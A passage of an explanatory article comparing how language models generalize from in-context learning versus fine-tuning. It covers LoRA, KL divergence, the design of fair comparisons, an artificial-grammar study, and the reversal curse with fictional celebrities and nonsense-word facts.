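# Generalization from in-context learning compared with fine-tuning

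## Learning from the prompt and learning by training

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It can take in new information in two ways. With in-context learning, a user puts the information in the prompt, the text that the model receives together with a question. With fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on the information, which changes the network's weights. A model often draws different conclusions from the same sentences depending on which method is used. This matters to anyone who has to get a changed law or a new price list into a model.

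### Prediction, loss and the gradient step

Language models work on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and computes again. The model's weights, often billions of numbers, determine how it computes these probabilities from the text.

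Training adjusts the weights so that real text becomes more probable. The usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens x₁ … x_T and weights θ, it is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}; θ)

where the sum runs over every position t. In words, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 costs about 0.1 nats, and one to which it gave 0.001 costs 6.9, so confident mistakes dominate.

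The gradient ∇L(θ) records, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. One gradient step moves every weight slightly the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. In practice, developers average the loss over a small batch of texts before each step, and optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately. Pretraining takes a very large number of these steps. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens of text.

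### Two places to put new information

Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen dataset. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the pretrained weights as Φ₀ and the fine-tuned ones as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is the total change from the gradient steps. In full fine-tuning, ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model, so each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 takes another 350 gigabytes.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. In GPT-3, whose layers have width 12,288, a square matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 hold 98,304 in total. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained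 model. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 and reduced the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

LoRA has since become the standard way to fine-tune large models, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), so a result about "fine-tuning" may well be a result about LoRA. The difference usually matters little if the developer sets LoRA up properly. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. It needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and it did worse when the experimenters applied it only to the network's attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had. A few hundred invented sentences should be well within its capacity, so if a LoRA run fails to learn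 them, the settings are the first thing to check.

In-context learning involves no gradient step, so the model's weights don't change. Instead, the tokens in the prompt influence the probabilities of the tokens that follow. To use the same information in a new conversation, the user has to supply the text again and pay again for the model to process it. The text also has to fit into the context window, the maximum length of input that the model accepts. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. The comparison is apt but incomplete, because a student taking an open-book exam has usually also studied, and a language model reading a prompt likewise relies on what it learned in pretraining.

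### One invented fact by both routes

To see what a model does with new information, experimenters need information it cannot already have. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made up sentences about nonsense creatures and things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Their simplest dataset has a hundred such comparisons. Each appears in ten training examples, each time after a randomly chosen opening such as "Did you know that".

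In fine-tuning, the model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) trains on these examples. The loss for the femp sentence is high at first, because nothing in pretraining makes "glon" a likely word after "femp are more dangerous than". Each gradient step makes "glon" more likely, and after enough steps the model completes the sentence correctly without the training documents in its prompt. For in-context learning, the experimenters instead put all the training documents in the prompt, followed by the question. The model can then use the sentence about femp and glon while it processes the question.

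The two predictions differ in what stands on each side of the semicolon:

- In context: p(answer | question, data; old weights)
- After fine-tuning: p(answer | question; new weights)

When a model learns from the prompt, the data are part of the text from which it predicts. After fine-tuning, the data are no longer in that text, and only their effect on the weights remains, which was set before anyone asked the question. Fine-tuning on "femp are more dangerous than glon" trains the model to predict that sentence from left to right, and the loss has no term for any sentence that begins with "glon". The model therefore may not also learn that glon are less dangerous than femp, and models fine-tuned on a relation in one direction often fail when asked for it in the other.

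### What a test asks, and how to score it

A test is in-distribution if its items come from the same source as the training items, and out-of-distribution if their source differs in some stated way. Ghosh and colleagues draw this distinction clearly by using artificial languages, in which a grammar with fixed probabilities generates strings of symbols. New strings from the same grammar make an in-distribution test, and strings from another grammar make an out-of-distribution one. The distinction is harder to make with ordinary text, and they complain that natural-language benchmarks often leave it vague.

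For the femp sentence, asking the model to complete "femp are more dangerous than" after an unfamiliar opening would be in-distribution, or nearly so. Asking about glon first is out-of-distribution, and the stated difference is the order of the two names. The label "out-of-distribution" is not very informative on its own, because a change of order and a change of subject may be hard for different reasons.

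Lampinen and colleagues score the reversed question by likelihood. They compute the probability that the model assigns to "glon are less dangerous than femp" and to "glon are more dangerous than femp", without showing it the two options side by side, and count the more probable one as its answer. This method takes little compute and spares the experimenter from interpreting free text. However, a longer candidate tends to get a lower probability because it has more tokens, so Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, compared the likelihood per token on most multiple-choice tasks. Some phrases are also common whatever the question, so on three datasets they divided each candidate's probability by its probability after a bare cue such as "Answer:". Even with these corrections, a right answer under likelihood scoring is weaker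 evidence than a right answer in free text. A model that gives the correct candidate a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01 is marked correct, though it would most likely write something else if it answered freely.

Another choice is whether to let the model write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) illustrates the difference with a two-hop question, one whose answer requires combining two separate facts. It asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature the year Taylor Swift was born. A model may first write that she was born in 1989, then that Camilo José Cela won that year. If the user tells it to answer immediately, it has to combine the two facts internally. Chain of thought blurs the line between learning from the prompt and learning by training. Once a fine-tuned model has written down a fact it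 learned in training, that fact is in its context, and the model reasons from it as if the user had supplied it.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "out-of-context reasoning" as a contrast to in-context learning. The term means the ability to recall facts from training and use them when the prompt has no direct connection to those facts. In the paper's example, developers fine-tune a model on documents stating that a company named Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot and that Pangolin answers in German. They then ask the model how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The right reply is in German, but the prompt mentions neither German nor Pangolin, and the experimenters do not allow a chain of thought.

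Evans, who co-wrote that earlier work, now defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when the steps do not appear in the context window. The two definitions mostly cover the same cases, but only the newer one covers a model that answers immediately from a prompt containing all the facts. The older definition is more useful for comparing the prompt with the weights because it is based on where the information is. Under that definition, out-of-context reasoning means using information from training to draw a conclusion when that information is absent from the prompt.

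### Measuring the distance between two predictions

Researchers sometimes care less about whether a model answers correctly than about how closely its predictions match another model's. Suppose that a model with the femp sentence in its prompt gives "less dangerous" a probability of 0.9 and "more dangerous" 0.1. Without the sentence, the same model has no basis for choosing and gives each 0.5. The model with the sentence is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. These terms come from distillation, in which a developer trains one model to match another's behavior. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one.

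The standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For probability distributions P and Q over the same answers x, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

For each answer this takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and then it averages those logarithms with P as the weights. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on which distribution comes first:

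- KL(teacher ‖ student) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats
- KL(student ‖ teacher) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

The second figure is larger because the student puts half of its probability on an answer to which the teacher assigns a low probability, and the second formula gives that answer half of the weight. The gap is wider when the teacher is more confident. With teacher probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the first direction gives about 0.69 nats and the second about 2.76.

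The first direction is called forward KL and the second reverse KL. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that training on forward KL pushes the student to give some probability to every answer that is likely under the teacher, which can make a small student spread its probability over too many answers. Reverse KL penalizes the student for producing answers that are unlikely under the teacher, but it lets the student miss good answers that it never produces. Neither is likely to cause much trouble when there are only two possible answers, but the choice between them can determine what the student writes over whole paragraphs.

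### The contrast in the GPT-3 paper

Before 2020, the normal way to apply a language model to a task was to pretrain it and then fine-tune it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. Brown and colleagues tested how well a model could do without fine-tuning. In what they called few-shot learning, the prompt contains solved examples of the task, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. They typically used 10 to 100 solved examples, as many as fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token window.

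Brown and colleagues expected fine-tuning to give strong benchmark scores but require a new dataset for every task. It also risked poor out-of-distribution generalization, since a large model trained on narrow data can learn accidental regularities in that data. Few-shot prompting needed far less data and carried less of that risk, but its results had so far been much worse. The researchers thought larger models might close the gap, because in-context learning seemed to improve with model size.

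Their results partly supported this. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task in the prompt. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

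These comparisons were between different models. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 for later, and Hu and colleagues reported results for a fine-tuned GPT-3 the following year. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 scored 40.6% with examples in the prompt and 89.5% after fine-tuning. On RTE, a smaller test of the same kind, the scores were 69.0% and 85.4%.

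Fine-tuning's better result does not show which route makes better use of the same information, because the MNLI prompt contained six examples, while the benchmark's training set has about 392,000. The tasks were also of familiar kinds, and Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether GPT-3 was learning from the examples in its prompt or only recognizing something it had met in pretraining. A fact about femp and glon removes that doubt, and an experimenter can use exactly the same sentences in the prompt and in fine-tuning. For anyone with a document the model has never seen, the remaining practical question is which route will let the model use the information where it is needed, including for questions that the document does not explicitly answer.

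## Setting up a fair comparison

Studies since GPT-3 have compared in-context learning and fine-tuning more directly, but they still disagree. Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to experimental set-up. They say a fair test needs a precisely specified task, equal resources, and a score that is comparable across the two methods. To meet these requirements, an experimenter has to choose the information, the amount of it, the base model, the tuning and the score, and a mistake in any of these choices can decide the result.

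### Information the model has not seen

A right answer is weak evidence of generalization if the model may have seen the material in pretraining, as with GPT-3's benchmarks. Ghosh and colleagues suspected that this was a problem with MNLI, the sentence-inference benchmark. Qwen-2.5-7B did much better on it than the other models with both in-context learning and fine-tuning, and MNLI had been public for six years when Qwen-2.5-7B came out. Qwen may just be better at inference. It is hard to tell with a public benchmark, so invented material is safer.

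When experimenters use real facts, they can at least test the base model on them before teaching it anything. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports such a test of six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. Accuracy was between 3.8% and 6.0%. It did not rise with model size, though it probably would have if the larger models had learned the facts in pretraining. For some runs, the researchers also removed every fact that the base model already got right.

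### The same data and the same base model

In-context learning and fine-tuning should use the same examples. In *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, Yin, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned on 1,600 examples but put at most 32 in the prompt. Prompting still did better in most of their comparisons, so the imbalance cannot explain their result. If fine-tuning had done better, they could not have ruled out its extra examples as the cause.

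When in-context learning and fine-tuning get the same amount of data, the context window often limits how many examples they can use. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, could not fit 32 examples from RTE into their models' 2,048-token context window, and ran their main comparison with 16. Such a comparison is fair, but it tests fine-tuning on far less data than a developer would normally use.

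Mosbach and colleagues' main complaint about earlier work was that it compared the two methods using different models. Most studies had set a prompted GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, against a fine-tuned model such as RoBERTa-large, with 350 million. In Mosbach and colleagues' own data, prompting seems to generalize better out of distribution when the largest prompted model is compared with the smallest fine-tuned ones, but that advantage disappears at equal size. *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022) has the same weakness. It recommends in-context learning over fine-tuning, but the prompted models had up to 175 billion parameters and the fine-tuned ones were separate models that, according to Ghosh and colleagues, were smaller.

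### Each route tuned to its best

The results of fine-tuning depend on the learning rate and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. The results of in-context learning depend on the order and wording of the examples and on whether the prompt repeats them. An experimenter who tunes only one method will tend to find that it performs better.

Ghosh and colleagues make this charge against two studies that favored in-context learning. Yin and colleagues trained for one epoch, and Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, trained for two to five. The charge seems fair against Yin and colleagues, because one epoch over 1,600 examples in batches of eight is only 200 gradient steps. They report that accuracy leveled off after about 100 steps, but their learning rate was shrinking toward zero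 for most of the run, which can also make a model stop improving. The charge is weaker against Awadalla and colleagues, because the amount of training depends on the size of the dataset as well as the number of epochs. They used two to five epochs when they fine-tuned on the whole of a large dataset, and ten or more when they had few examples.

Poorly chosen training settings can considerably lower a fine-tuned model's score. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2 models on 23 reasoning tasks, most with 150 training examples. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 69.7% with the learning rate and number of epochs chosen separately for each task, and 60.2% with one setting for all tasks. That 9.5-point drop is large enough to reverse a comparison, though it was the largest of six cases and partly reflects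 their unusual training procedure. With ordinary shuffled training, a single setting reached 68.1%.

The experimenter also has to choose the settings without looking at the test results. Mosbach and colleagues compared ways of picking a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in training. Only their largest models generalized well out of distribution when they picked by in-distribution score, but smaller models did too when they picked by out-of-distribution score. The second method shows whether a good checkpoint exists, but it doesn't show whether a developer would find it.

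Fine-tuning settings can be chosen using separate validation data, but when there are only 30 examples, this leaves even less data for training. Bornschein and colleagues instead use prequential evaluation, in which the model goes through the examples one at a time and predicts each one before training on it. This lets them use every example for both testing and training. They choose the setting with the best average score over the whole sequence, then report the final score on a test set that wasn't used to make that choice.

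A fair comparison also tries several prompts. Mosbach and colleagues drew ten sets of examples and, on most datasets, used three wordings with each set, for 30 runs per condition. With a single prompt, an experimenter can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the choice between in-context learning and fine-tuning or from the prompt's wording.

### A score that means the same for both

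Ghosh and colleagues object to comparing fine-tuning and in-context learning by their loss on held-out text, because the two losses come from different conditions. Fine-tuning changes the weights and leaves the prompt empty, while in-context learning keeps the old weights and fills the prompt with examples. If the losses differ, the experimenter cannot tell whether the prompt or the weights made the difference. The loss can also fall for reasons unrelated to what the experimenter wants to teach. For example, a prompt full of digit strings makes digits more probable, which lowers the loss on any digit string, grammatical or not.

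Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, take nearly the opposite view and compare the routes by loss. They measure how many bits each route saves on a held-out query, relative to the same base model:

gain = log₂ [p(query after learning) / p(query under the base model)]

The base model's probability is the same for both routes, so it cancels when one gain is subtracted from the other. They then prove that the expected gain has three parts:

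expected gain = information stored about the query + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is the improvement from correcting the base model's general expectations, such as by teaching it that the text will consist of digits. Even a prompt with no information about the query can provide this improvement. Decoding loss is how much worse the model does because it uses its stored information imperfectly.

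I don't think this refutes Ghosh and colleagues, because the formula also shows that a route can save many bits through prior repair alone, which is their concern. But they go too far in calling a direct comparison infeasible. For one base model and one set of queries, the loss shows which route predicts better, though not whether the model has learned the rule.

Measured accuracy depends on how strictly answers are graded. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) graded fine-tuned models both strictly and leniently, with the lenient grade allowing approximately correct answers. After training that repeated the same statement of each fact, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher than strict accuracy. After training on varied examples of each fact, the difference was 3 to 4 points. Varied examples would therefore show a much larger advantage under strict grading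 than under lenient grading. The same could happen when comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned one if either tends to phrase its answers loosely, so both grades are worth reporting.

### Why equal data is not equal compute

Ghosh and colleagues give both methods the same data but not the same compute, because the methods use compute at different times. Fine-tuning uses more during training and in-context learning uses more for every question, although in their measurements in-context learning took less memory. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) notes that the compute needed to process a prompt grows with the square of its length, since the model relates each token to the others, while the compute needed for fine-tuning grows in proportion to the data. No fixed ratio converts one method's compute into the other's, because the total depends on how many questions users will ask.

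### A test with artificial languages

Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, follows these criteria more closely than the studies they criticize. They taught models the artificial languages mentioned earlier. Each language's grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols, and each rule has a probability. To generate a string, one starts with a single symbol and keeps replacing symbols until only tokens of the language remain.

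In their main language the tokens are the digits 1 to 9. At the lowest level of the grammar, each symbol has two equally likely replacements:

- A10 becomes 3 1 or 1 2 3
- A11 becomes 6 5 or 6 4 5
- A12 becomes 9 8 7 or 8 7

One level up, A15 becomes either A11 A12 A10 or A12 A10 A11. It can produce 6 5 8 7 3 1 with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, because this takes four choices between two rules. Two more levels combine such pieces into strings of about 50 tokens. The researchers' example of a complete string has probability (1/2)²³, or about one in eight million, so memorizing the training strings helps little with new ones.

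The study combined two grammars with three sets of tokens (digits, Latin letters, and tokens that rarely appeared in pretraining) to make six languages. Training sets ranged from 1 to 1,024 strings, doubling each time, and the test set had 1,024 other strings. The study tested 18 open models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia and OPT families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, and repeated each experiment with three random samples of training strings.

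Fine-tuning updated all the weights for 50 epochs. In-context learning used the same strings, joined with a separator such as a semicolon and given without instructions, so differences in how models interpret instructions could not affect the result. Examples were repeated up to 16 times in the prompt, and the comparison used the best epoch for fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions for in-context learning. Repeating the examples made in-context learning worse.

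### The discriminative test

Ghosh and colleagues score the models by testing whether grammatical strings get a lower loss than near misses. They make a near miss by adding, deleting or replacing one token at a random place in a grammatical string. Some edits produce another grammatical string. For example, deleting the 9 from 9 8 7 leaves 8 7, which the grammar also allows. A parser, which checks strings against the grammar, therefore has to confirm that each near miss is ungrammatical.

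The score is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw this curve, one accepts every string whose loss is below some threshold, and plots the share of grammatical strings accepted against the share of ungrammatical ones as the threshold rises. The area beneath it has a simpler meaning:

AUC = P(loss of a random grammatical string < loss of a random ungrammatical string)

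An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose that three grammatical strings have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, and three near misses have losses of 1.4, 1.8 and 2.0. The grammatical string has the lower loss in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Adding 0.5 to all six losses would not change it. The test suits a comparison between routes because making every string more probable to the same degree doesn't affect the score.

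It also reveals incomplete learning that the loss on grammatical strings can hide. As Ghosh and colleagues added training strings, the loss fell on both grammatical strings and near misses. An experimenter who measured the loss only on grammatical strings might think the model had learned the language when it had learned only roughly what the strings look like.

The test needs more care with natural language than with artificial languages. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) examined 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not matched. A sentence's probability also depends on its meaning, so a grammatical sentence about something odd can be less probable than an ungrammatical one about something ordinary. It is better to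 compare each sentence with an altered version of itself. Ghosh and colleagues did roughly this on MNLI by keeping the two sentences fixed and changing only the label.

### What Ghosh and colleagues found

On new strings from the training language, fine-tuning won. Every model eventually passed an AUC of 0.99 after enough training examples, such as 512. In-context results were lower and varied much more between models:

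| Model family | Fine-tuning, mean AUC (1 to 1,024 strings) | In context, mean AUC (up to 32 strings) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The columns cover different numbers of strings because some models could not fit more than 32 in their prompts, so subtracting one column from the other would overstate the gap between the two methods. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning still did better in most models, and its lead usually grew with the number of strings. Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B did almost as well with in-context learning as with fine-tuning.

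Limited prompt space does not fully explain the shortfall, because Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B accept 128,000 tokens but stopped improving before the prompt reached 1,536 strings, or about 77,000 tokens. The best epoch for fine-tuning is also relevant to the dispute about short training runs. The median was 7.5 for Llama-2, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama-3, so a limit of five epochs would have held back many of these models.

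For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers altered the grammar's rules one at a time, turning 1 2 3 into 1 3 2, then 6 5 into 5 6, and so on, to get five languages increasingly far from the original. In-context learning and fine-tuning performed about equally, both doing well on the nearest language and poorly on the other four. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless recommend in-context learning when the test language differs, because leaving the weights unchanged keeps the model's general abilities. That is plausible, but the similar results for the two methods don't show it.

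In their check on MNLI, by contrast, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, where out-of-distribution meant sentence pairs from a different genre. They take this as a sign that genre is too vague to define a distribution. It could equally mean that the tie is specific to changes in grammar rules, and I don't think their data can decide between the two explanations.

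They also asked whether the two routes have the same inductive bias, meaning that they tend to make the same things easy to learn. They measured this by correlating the two routes' losses on identical test strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of training strings grew. The routes thus seem to start out alike and diverge as the model becomes proficient. But the correlation may also fall partly because, once a model has learned the language well, its losses on grammatical strings may differ by little more than noise.

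In-context results depended heavily on which tokens were used. In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing the digits with other tokens changed the scores more than replacing the grammar did, and the token change had a larger effect in context than after fine-tuning. In-context learning did worst with tokens that were rare in pretraining. Invented material with very unfamiliar symbols therefore puts in-context learning at a disadvantage, so new statements made from familiar pieces of words are probably a better choice.

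### What the experiment leaves out

The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the newest model families date from 2024. Ghosh and colleagues argue that larger models would not change the in-distribution result, because fine-tuning would improve along with in-context learning. But in their own experiments, fine-tuning already scored above 0.99 and did not benefit from model size, so it has almost no room to improve, while in-context learning has plenty. In-context learning with a large current model might well match fine-tuning.

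They also used one learning rate per model family instead of searching for the best one, so the fine-tuning scores may be somewhat too low with few examples. They did not test LoRA or models trained to follow instructions, and all six languages are context-free.

The biggest omission is meaning, which was left out on purpose to isolate pattern learning. The strings state no facts, and the test only measures whether the model recognizes more strings of the same kind. A model could score perfectly and still fail to reverse the fact about femp and glon.

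## Testing whether a learned fact can be reversed

Anyone who reads that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can also say who directed that film. The question is a reversal because it asks for the same relation in the opposite direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that models fine-tuned on a fact in one direction almost never answer the reversed question correctly, although they do so easily when the fact is in the prompt. Reversal is a good first test for comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning because the question needs no information beyond the fact itself.

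### The fictional celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a name and a description intended to fit only that person. The researchers assigned these pairs at random to three sets of 30:

- Name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"
- Description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"
- Both orders, in separate documents

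Every fact came in 30 wordings that kept its order. The two one-order sets therefore had 900 documents each, and the both-order set had 1,800. The researchers fine-tuned on all 3,600 documents and tested only the one-order facts.

The both-order set contains 30 people whose facts appear in both orders. It was included to give the model a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. Without it, a critic could say that nothing in the training data suggested they were.

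The test prompts used new wordings, and an answer counted only if it matched exactly. The largest GPT-3 scored as follows:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Reversed question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. This difficulty can't explain the 0.0% beside it, because when a fact gives the name first, the reversed question asks for the name.

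A model that scores zero could still have learned something, if the correct name became more probable without becoming the most probable. Berglund and colleagues therefore gave the model a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs. The random name was slightly more probable in 11 of them. This may be because some of the random names came from facts in which the name follows the description, so the model had been trained to produce those names after a description.

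More data did not help. After training on 40,000 documents, the smallest GPT-3 answered 99.9% of questions about description-first facts in the trained order and none in reverse. The failure also appeared in Llama models trained on instructions for answering particular questions. They followed more than 80% of the instructions that put the question before the answer, but fewer than 7% of those that put the answer first.

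Every size of GPT-3 reversed at least 96% of the facts when the fact was in the prompt, and nearly all the scores were 100%. But the prompted and fine-tuned models were not given the same data. The prompt held three solved examples and the one fact being tested, while the fine-tuned model had to pick the right fact out of 90.

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts that GPT-4 had learned in its original training. GPT-4 could name the parents of famous people 79% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. When given the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they could not check how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data. The selection of pairs also favored the parent question, since the researchers reversed only those for which GPT-4 had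 already named the parent correctly.

### The same celebrities in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on the same data, Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 3,600 examples or put the entire dataset in its prompt. They then gave the model the description of a celebrity whose name came before the description in the data, and compared the likelihood it assigned to the correct name with the likelihoods of three random wrong names. Guessing would score 25%, and the model scored close to that before it had seen the data.

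With the dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had been trained to produce after a description, whatever the description was. It therefore chose names from the both-order set over the correct names, which had never appeared in that position.

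Lampinen described the experiment in a Stanford lecture in May 2026. Summify's *Stanford CS25*, a machine-written summary of the lecture, gives scores of 26% after fine-tuning and 99% in context. It describes 26% as worse than chance, although chance with four options is 25%. Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2026), another machine-written summary, also gives the 99% figure. The newest version of the paper, which is the better authority for the fine-tuned result, reports a score near zero.

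Both figures could be right if the wrong names were drawn from different groups. Suppose the experimenter draws three wrong names at random from 29 other name-first celebrities and the 30 in the both-order set. All three will be name-first celebrities only about 11% of the time. A model that always ranks both-order names above name-first ones, and otherwise guesses, would score about 3%. If all the wrong names belonged to name-first celebrities, the same model would score 25%. Experimenters who use likelihood scoring should therefore report how they chose the wrong answers. Under either figure, fine-tuning taught the model essentially nothing about the reversed facts.

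### A smaller gap with nonsense words

Lampinen and colleagues ran the same comparison on their hundred statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin.

In-context learning scored lower here than it had with the celebrities, so the smaller gap does not mean that fine-tuning handles these reversals well. The researchers suspected that the nonsense words caused the drop. To check, they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words and put that dataset in the prompt. Accuracy fell considerably, which is consistent with the poor in-context results that Ghosh and colleagues got with rare tokens.

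The celebrity test also requires the model to connect a description to a missing name, while in the nonsense test both candidate answers contain both names and the model only has to prefer "less dangerous" to "more dangerous". Guessing between two candidates scores 50%, which limits how large a gap the test can show. To test recall, an experimenter should use a question that leaves out one of the names.

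The curse is also weaker when a fact belongs to a larger body of related knowledge, where fine-tuning alone reverses some facts.

### Why the reversed question gets no training

A language model can give "A is B" a high probability and "B is A" a low one without contradiction, because they are different strings. Bayes' rule does not link them, since it relates the probability of B given A to that of A given B only when both describe the same event. The two sentences are connected only by their meaning, which the training loss does not measure.

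Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, work this out for a simplified model with a single layer, in which A and B are single tokens. The model's knowledge is a table Y, whose entry Y[B, A] is the support that seeing A gives to predicting B. When the model trains to predict B from a text that contains A but not B, the gradients of the loss L are:

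- ∂L/∂Y[B, A] = −β(1 − p(B)), so the support of A for B rises
- ∂L/∂Y[C, A] = β p(C), so the support of A for any other token C falls
- ∂L/∂Y[C, B] = 0 for every token C, so nothing in B's column changes

Here β is the share of the model's attention that goes to A. The reversed question depends on B's column, because there the model is given B and has to predict A.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, the table starts at zero, and A is the only token in view, so β is 1. Each token starts with a probability of 0.25. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises Y[B, A] by 0.75 and lowers the other three entries in that column by 0.25. The probability of B after A rises to about 0.48, while the probability of A after B is still 0.25. Jeon and colleagues prove that with further training the first probability approaches 1 and the second does not change.

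In a large model, unlike in this table, many tokens share the same weights, so a step that helps one prediction could in principle help another. Berglund and colleagues suggest that learning "A is B" may slightly change the model's representation of A to include information about B. The gradient step depends only on predicting B from A, not on later questions about B, for which it would make sense to change the representation of B as well.

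Results for recent models are still much like those in the table. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on facts stated in one direction. On most of their datasets, the model scored 99% or 100% when tested in that direction and between 0% and 3% in the other.

Models have no difficulty reversing a fact when the prompt contains it, because A and B are both in the prompt. Pretraining also gives them practice at this. Berglund and colleagues point out that ordinary documents often state a fact in one order and then refer to it in the other, so a model that can reverse what it has just read predicts such documents better.

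Letting a fine-tuned model reason before it answers helps little with reversals, because to write the fact down, the model would have to start with the name, which is what the question asks for. Lampinen reported in his lecture, according to Recall, that reinforcement learning could train a model to recall relevant facts before answering, but that this did little for reversals. The model did better than chance only by listing everything it had seen in the dataset, which would be impractical with a large body of facts.

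### Training a model to fill in blanks

If left-to-right prediction causes the curse, a different training objective should weaken it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported early evidence for this. It compared Llama models, which learn by predicting the next token, with GLM models, which can also learn by filling in blanks. The curse was stronger after next-token training.

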